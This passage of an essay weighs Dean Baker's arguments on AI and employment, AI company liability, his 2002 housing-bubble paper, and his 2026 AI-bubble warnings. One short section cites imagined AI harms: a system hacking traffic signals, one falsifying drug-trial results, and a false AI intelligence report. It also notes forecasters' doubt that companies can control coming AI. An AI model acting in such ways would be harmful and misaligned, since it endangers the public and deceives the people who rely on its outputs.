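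Baker says that AI has had no noticeable effect on employment outside a few narrow sectors, and the Stanford figures are compatible with that. If about five million people in their early twenties work in the exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall is roughly a million jobs. Like the loss of Yang's truck drivers, that would be too small to stand out in national productivity.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, thinks AI could already do far more than employers use it for. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council, which has a staff of about 35, did when he ran it. He was a junior member of its staff under Bill Clinton, and believes AI could do 95 percent of that job, which was mostly analysis and writing. He does not think AI could do the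 chair's job, because that is mainly meetings, briefings and testimony.

This is one person's judgement about one unusual office, and Furman says the essay has almost no data. Still, he knows the work well, and going from 35 people to ten would mean three and a half times as much output per person. If even a modest share of office work is like this, the figures from early 2026 reflect slow change in organisations more than the limits of the technology.

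That weakens Baker's first claim as a forecast. He again found "limited evidence of an impact of AI on the labor market" in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report* on 4 December 2026. That may well be accurate, but the lack of an effect so far is weak evidence about the next ten years, and Baker has pointed out that official forecasters missed the productivity upturn of 1995.

Even economists who reject the most dramatic predictions may expect much more growth than Baker does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, but suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. In a country whose workforce is barely growing, nearly all of that growth would have to come from productivity, which would rise by about half or more in a decade.

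### If AI can do nearly every task

Baker's second claim matters more if the boom does come. He makes it in the October post, where he writes that dealing with AI's productivity gains, "no matter how large, is a simple problem". His evidence comes from a period when machines could do only some kinds of work. A farmhand replaced by a tractor in 1950 could take a job in a factory or an office, because tractors could not do those jobs.

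Some forecasters expect AI to remove much of this escape route soon. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and employers might take years to use it. Plumbers and nurses would still have work that software alone cannot do.

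In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) examine how much that remaining work matters. They model the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential, so a large amount of one cannot make up for a lack of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links.

For example, suppose production requires two tasks, and total output Y is given by 1/Y = 1/A + 1/B, where A and B are the amounts of each task done. Half the workers do each task and produce 100 units of it, so Y is 50. If machines can then do the first task in unlimited quantities, output rises only to 100, because people still do only 100 units of the second task. If all the displaced workers move to the second task and double it to 200, output reaches 200. It then stops growing until people get better at that task or machines can do it.

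In this example, workers' labour is the only scarce thing left, so in a competitive market nearly all the income goes to them. This supports Baker, since it suggests AI could make the average worker much richer as long as people can move into essential work that machines cannot do. But the example treats all workers as alike, so it offers less reassurance to an accountant who has to become a care assistant.

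In a March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data since 1950 and projected it forward, though they call the numbers preliminary. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The results depend on an estimate of which tasks firms automated in the past. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by querying ChatGPT and describe it as a "heroic measurement". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that growth speeds up sharply only once machines do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. After finishing that essay, Jones took leave from Stanford to become an employee of Anthropic, a leading AI company.

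The model also shows that Baker's remedies (shorter hours, minimum wages and unions) would protect pay only while employers need workers. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine does it more cheaply than a person. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $5, no employer has a reason to pay that person more than $5 for it. Halving the working week would then give twice as many people half as many hours, still at $5 an hour. A $28 minimum wage would lead employers to choose the machine, and a strike would put no pressure on a company that could replace the strikers overnight.

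Baker argues that institutions determine who gets the gains. In the Hinton post he wrote that without patents, copyrights and enforceable non-disclosure agreements, it was "almost impossible to imagine" AI leading to inequality. In a 2024 Economic Policy Institute report, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer similarly blame employers' power over workers rather than technology itself.

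Abolishing the monopolies would make AI software cheap, but people would still own the data centres, power stations, robots and land. If labour were worth little, most income would go to those owners, and people with only their work to sell could not buy much even at low prices.

In an undated post on CEPR's site, Baker writes that if jobs ran short the government could "send out checks to increase demand". This could work under complete automation if the payments were most people's main income, funded by taxing the owners of the machines or by making the public an owner. So Baker is right that even complete automation need not make people poor. But preventing that poverty would take a much larger political change than a shorter working week, and workers would have to win it without the power to withhold their labour. He admits that billionaires may keep buying politicians to block even the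 shorter week.

### Making AI companies liable

Baker has written less about AI safety than about AI's effect on jobs. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, a post of 26 September 2026, he says sensible regulation would be desirable but he does not trust the Trump administration to run it. He would instead rely on existing law, through civil suits and state prosecutions. Companies would pay for any harm their systems caused, and their chief executives could go to prison if they pushed ahead without proper safeguards. He compares such executives to drunk drivers, whom the law punishes because they knowingly raise the risk of an accident.

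The disasters that he has in mind include an AI system that hacks a city's traffic signals and one that falsifies the results of a drug trial. He also cites a false AI intelligence report that led the US Navy to send helicopters to board a Chinese cargo ship, before someone checked the information and called them back. He dismisses human extinction as "millions or even billions of times" less likely than accidents of this kind, but gives no basis for those odds. (The version in Money Trail two days later says only "millions".)

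Liability suits the accidents he describes, because victims could sue companies that have the money to pay them. It works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company could not pay for the rest of the damage. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on course to control the AI they expect in 2027.

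## Two bubble warnings, housing in 2002 and AI in 2026

In August 2002, CEPR published Baker's best-known paper, *The Run-Up in Home Prices*. American house prices had risen 47 percent in seven years, nearly 30 percent more than inflation. The rise beyond inflation had added about $2.6 trillion to homeowners' wealth, or more than $35,000 each. Baker looked for a change in supply or demand that could explain it, found none, and concluded that this was an asset bubble, in which people were paying high prices because they expected to sell at higher ones.

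His main test compared house prices with rents. If stronger demand or a shortage of housing had been driving up house prices, rents would have risen too. Rents had risen only about 10 percent more than inflation, which left two thirds of the increase in house prices unexplained. House prices had also outpaced rents in the late 1970s and late 1980s, and both times they had later fallen relative to rents. The vacancy rate for rental homes was 9.1 percent, the highest since records began in 1960.

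Rising incomes did not explain the increase either. Median family income grew 2.3 percent a year between 1993 and 2000. It had grown faster during the postwar boom, yet housing became only slightly more expensive relative to other goods, because builders kept up with demand. From 1951 to 1994 rents and consumer prices both rose about 3.3 percent a year. Baker expected new construction to bring prices down again, especially as the baby boomers approached retirement and needed less space.

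Low interest rates were a more plausible explanation. Mortgage rates had dropped to about 6.4 percent, but inflation had dropped too. After subtracting inflation, borrowers were paying about 5.3 percent, compared with 4.5 percent in 1993. Even if borrowers expected inflation to return to 2.5 percent, the real rate was 3.9 percent, not much lower than before the boom. Baker added that if low rates were holding prices up, prices would fall when rates rose.

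He expected home prices to fall by 11 to 22 percent, leaving many people owing more than their homes were worth. He expected defaults to follow, which could put serious stress on the financial system.

### Harvard's reply and the crash

Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies argued in 2003 that the housing market was sound, and Baker responded that October in *An Analysis of The Harvard Center's Case Against the Housing Bubble*. The Center had noted that household income grew almost as fast as house prices between 1991 and 2001. Baker replied that the price index tracks repeat sales of the same houses. A family whose income rises 10 percent may spend 10 percent more on a car, but it expects a better car. From 1955 to 1973, family income grew 5.7 percent a year, while the price of shelter grew only 3.3 percent.

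The Center also expected 1.2 million new households a year to support demand, while builders were adding more than 1.8 million homes a year. Some of those homes replaced demolished houses or became second homes, so the surplus was smaller than the gap between the two figures, but the empty rental homes were also a sign of oversupply.

The two sides also disagreed about interest rates. The Center thought they would stay low, while Baker cited a forecast that ten-year government bonds would yield an average of 5.7 percent from 2005 to 2008. The yield averaged less than 5 percent in each of those years. The Center was closer on long-term rates, but house prices collapsed anyway. However, the Federal Reserve did raise short-term rates sharply, which hurt people with adjustable mortgages.

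House prices kept rising until 2006. Baker sold his Washington flat in 2004 and began renting. In November 2006 he forecast a recession for 2007, and one began in December 2007.

By early 2012, the Case-Shiller national index had fallen by more than a quarter from its peak. Even then, house prices were slightly higher in dollars than when Baker published his paper, though about 15 percent lower after inflation. His estimate of what houses were worth was therefore quite good, but selling in 2002 did not save anyone much money. The warning was far more valuable to people thinking of buying in 2005.

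Baker estimated that the larger of the two price falls he considered would raise the unemployment rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The rate actually rose by about five points, to 10 percent, after the bubble had grown for another four years and its collapse had brought down much of the banking system.

### How clear were the signs?

Federal Reserve economists Gerardi, Foote and Willen argued in *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010) that optimism about house prices had been reasonable. They found that most economists who studied the market had declined to say whether it was a bubble. Those who had warned of one early, as Baker had, lost credibility when prices kept rising.

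The best argument against a bubble came from Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai in 2005. They argued that rent should be compared with the yearly cost of owning, not directly with the house's price. That cost includes interest, property tax, maintenance and compensation for risk, minus tax breaks and the expected rise in the house's value. If it is 6 percent of the price, a house that rents for $12,000 a year is worth $200,000 (12,000 ÷ 0.06). At 5 percent, the same house is worth $240,000, so prices can rise by a fifth without any change in rents. On this measure, houses in most of the 46 cities they studied were not unusually expensive in 2004.

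The calculation depends heavily on how fast buyers expect prices to rise. If they lower their expectation by one percentage point a year, the cost of owning rises back from 5 to 6 percent and the house loses a sixth of its value. Himmelberg and his co-authors sensibly used each city's average price growth over 25 years, but buyers expected faster growth. Karl Case and Robert Shiller surveyed recent buyers in four areas in 2003 and found that they expected prices to rise 12 to 16 percent a year for the next decade.

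Gerardi and colleagues also appealed to the theory that asset prices are close to unpredictable. On this theory, if houses had been obviously overvalued, investors would have bet against them and prices would have fallen at once. They write that the reasoning of John Paulson, who made a fortune betting against subprime mortgages, would have earned "a zero on an undergraduate finance exam". But betting against houses was difficult until the middle of the decade, when banks began selling contracts that paid out if subprime loans failed. Before then, pessimists could refuse to buy houses but could do little to push prices down.

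So rents alone did not prove there was a bubble, and Baker was more certain than his evidence allowed. That uncertainty is a weaker excuse for the lenders. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that investors understood how badly subprime loans would perform if prices fell. A bank that thought Baker might be right had enough reason to avoid lending to people with no down payment, even if it wasn't convinced.

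### Bailouts

In 2010, readers of the *Real-World Economics Review* voted Baker third for its Revere Award, behind Steve Keen and Nouriel Roubini. The award honoured economists who had warned the public of the financial crisis. Baker had by then written two books about the crisis. *Plunder and Blunder* (2009) describes the stock and housing bubbles and blames the Fed and other economists for ignoring them, and *False Profits* (2010) adds proposals for recovery.

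Baker opposed the $700 billion bank bailout of 2008 and still does. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, a post from 2 November 2026, he calls the claim that it prevented a second Great Depression "crap", because governments can end a depression by spending. He argues that the banks could have gone through bankruptcy or a government restructuring. Their shareholders would have lost everything, but deposit insurance would have protected customers.

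Enough government spending could have prevented a long depression without a bailout, but it would have come too late to stop the panic that followed Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy in September 2008. Investors rushed to withdraw money from funds they had thought were safe, and ordinary companies struggled to borrow. Congress did not pass a large stimulus until February 2009, and Baker thought even that was too small.

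He wants the same treatment for AI companies if they fail. He would make exceptions for bank deposits and for most annuities sold by insurers that had lent to the industry, but would not compensate people whose retirement accounts lost money. He would have the government replace the lost demand by spending on health care, education, childcare and clean energy.

### An AI bubble

By the summer of 2025, Baker was arguing that AI companies' share prices were hard to justify. He returned to the point in *When Does the AI Bubble Burst?*, published in March 2026. In June, CEPR launched a weekly *AI Bubble Monitor* comparing the stock market with past averages.

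In the March post, Baker compares stock prices with profits, as he compared house prices with rents in 2002. His first example is Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which was then worth $4.8 trillion. For investors to earn 10 percent a year, the company would have to be worth about $12.5 trillion in ten years (4.8 × 1.1¹⁰). At a price of 20 times yearly earnings, it would need profits of more than $600 billion a year. Baker thinks that investors in something so risky must be hoping for returns of 15 or 20 percent, and that Nvidia would then need 25 or 30 percent of all corporate profits in 2036.

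This test is weaker than the one he used for houses, because it depends on profits that nobody can measure yet, such as Nvidia's in 2036. For houses, he could compare prices with rents, which the government measures every month. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy can accept Baker's arithmetic and still buy the shares.

On 19 September 2026, in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*, Baker estimated what a crash would do to the economy. Annual spending on computers, related equipment and software had risen by about $500 billion since 2023, and he attributed 80 percent of that rise to AI. He added $30 billion for data centres, for a total of $430 billion of investment that might disappear. He then supposed that the stock market, worth about $80 trillion, would lose 20 to 30 percent of its value.

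Falling share prices reduce consumption through the wealth effect. Economists usually estimate that people spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar they lose in share wealth. Baker used 6 cents for each dollar of housing wealth in the housing paper. The table compares that paper's figures with his September estimate and the larger one in the November post on bailouts.

| | Housing, August 2002 | AI, 19 September 2026 | AI, 2 November 2026 |
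|---|---|---|---|
| Investment lost per year | $63–136 billion | $430 billion | close to $1 trillion |
| Wealth lost | $1.3–2.6 trillion | $16–24 trillion | $30–40 trillion |
| Consumption lost per year | $79–158 billion | $480–720 billion | $900 billion–1.2 trillion |
| Total as a share of GDP | 1.4–2.9% | 3–4% | about 6–7% |

The November figures are larger for two reasons. Baker now supposes that share prices might return to their historic average relative to earnings, which would wipe out about half the market's value. He also seems to count all AI investment instead of mostly the rise since 2023, though he gives no breakdown.

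The loss of 3 to 4 percent estimated in September would already mean a severe recession, and Baker expects it to raise unemployment by two to three percentage points. The estimate is too high in one respect, because the United States imports much of its AI equipment, so part of the loss would fall on factories abroad. But it leaves out the further cuts in spending that follow when people lose their jobs or lenders fail, and those cuts caused much of the damage after 2007.

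Baker also assumes that the Fed would slash interest rates in a crash. That may be harder than it was in 2008. In early December 2026 inflation was still high, and futures prices implied about a 95 percent chance that the Fed would raise rates that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

### A million papers per household

In *The AI Economics Don't Add Up*, a post of 21 November, Baker says the AI giants need at least $1 trillion a year in revenue to break even, and probably $1.5 trillion. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of a word. A twenty-page paper takes about 13,000 tokens, so a million tokens cover roughly 75 papers. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell cheap models at 50 cents per million tokens of output.

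At that price, $1 trillion buys 2 million trillion tokens, or 150 trillion papers. That is about 1.1 million papers per year for each of the 137 million American households, or 1.6 million with $1.5 trillion of revenue.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is misleading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of about $81 billion at the end of October, and Xinhua put OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November. By Baker's method, their combined $131 billion is already equivalent to 143,000 papers per household, or almost 400 a day. Because the method makes existing sales look impossible, it is not much use for judging future ones.

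Baker's calculation goes wrong mainly because customers often pay far more than 50 cents per million tokens. In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, published a day earlier, Baker notes that the most advanced models cost as much as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the trillion dollars comes to about 14,000 papers per household instead of 1.1 million. Many of the buyers are businesses, and some are abroad, though Baker expects Chinese competitors to limit foreign sales. Papers are also a poor unit for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent that spends hours writing and testing software can easily use a million tokens on one job, which Baker's method would count as 75 papers.

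Baker does not show where the $1 trillion comes from. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $452 billion of that by the end of 2030. This averages roughly $110 billion a year, about a third more than its revenue in October. Anthropic has other costs, and the remaining commitments come after 2030, but these commitments alone require far less than half a trillion dollars a year.

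### Is the spending justified?

Defenders of the spending can point to rapid revenue growth. Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier and more than in the first half of the year, according to Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*. But its growth had slowed and its costs had jumped, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company was also making an operating loss again. OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the fourth quarter.

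Share prices also look less extreme when compared with expected profits. John Higgins of Capital Economics, a research firm, calculated in autumn 2025 that American shares cost about 22.6 times the next year's expected earnings, below the level at which the dotcom bubble burst (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026 the ratio for big technology companies was its lowest since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). Baker prefers a measure that uses ten years of past earnings, which makes shares look expensive when profits have recently soared. However, much of the recent profit at companies like Nvidia comes from AI spending. If that spending stopped, the profits would shrink, and the shares would turn out to have been expensive.

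The broader case is that AI companies could sell something worth a large part of the world's wages. American employers spend about $16 trillion a year on pay and benefits, so $1 trillion is around 6 percent of that, not counting foreign customers. If AI can do most office work by 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks is quite possible, businesses might gladly pay that much.

They might not have to, though, and this is the best part of Baker's argument. Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download and run, and Alibaba charges 47 cents for a million output tokens from one of its cheap models. If such models are good enough for most work, competition will hold prices down and the gains will go to AI's users. AI could then be extremely useful even if its makers' shares were far too expensive. Chinese AI shares fell about 40 percent in 2026 while Chinese models gained customers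 around the world.

Baker goes too far when he says that almost nobody has any use for the most advanced models. It is hard to see how OpenAI and Anthropic could earn $131 billion a year mainly from cheap tokens and $20 subscriptions. *The Big Problem With AI*, his post of 26 October, gives a better reason to doubt the revenue. He cites data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, showing that 1 percent of firms account for 80 percent of business spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of those firms seem to be AI companies that depend on venture capital. If investors stop funding them, some of the revenue that now justifies the boom will disappear.

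### When bubbles burst

Baker refuses to give a date for the crash. In his 7 September post, *The Timing of the AI Bubble Burst and the Subprime Collapse*, he discusses another writer's suggestion that the date was predictable. Many subprime mortgages had low introductory rates that jumped after two or three years, and AI companies will similarly have to start paying for data centres when these open, many in 2027 and 2028.

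Baker liked the comparison but rejected the conclusion. Subprime borrowers had faced the same jump in 2005 and 2006, and most escaped it by refinancing at another low rate, which they could do only while house prices were rising. Similarly, AI companies can borrow to pay for their leases as long as investors believe in future profits. A crash could also come before the bills are due, if the cloud companies building the data centres decide that their tenants will never be able to pay.

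This is a sensible account of how bubbles end, but it makes the warning hard to disprove. If share prices keep rising, Baker can say that investors still believe. The 2002 paper at least set out how far house prices should fall relative to rents. His AI posts give a range of possible losses, but the only level of profit or revenue they give that would persuade him there was no bubble is $1 trillion, and he does not explain that figure.

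AI shares fell heavily in the autumn of 2026. By October, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was paying more than 16 percent interest on its long-term debt. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost 10 percent in the week ending 20 November. Baker described it as the index's worst week since the pandemic and called the plunge in AI shares "a good beginning".

The index then regained 8.2 percent in six trading days and finished November down 3.8 percent, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026). On 4 December it fell 2.4 percent after news of OpenAI's disappointing revenue. Nvidia lost 7.8 percent and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years.

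Besides AI revenue, investors were worried about rising interest rates and about Nvidia, whose chief executive had just been questioned by senators about chips that ended up in China. Baker also expects an AI crash to spread to the rest of the market, as the dotcom crash did when Ford lost more than 70 percent of its value. That had not happened by 4 December. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Unemployment was 4 percent, and the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, higher than at any time in the summer of 2025, when Baker was already arguing that AI shares were overpriced.
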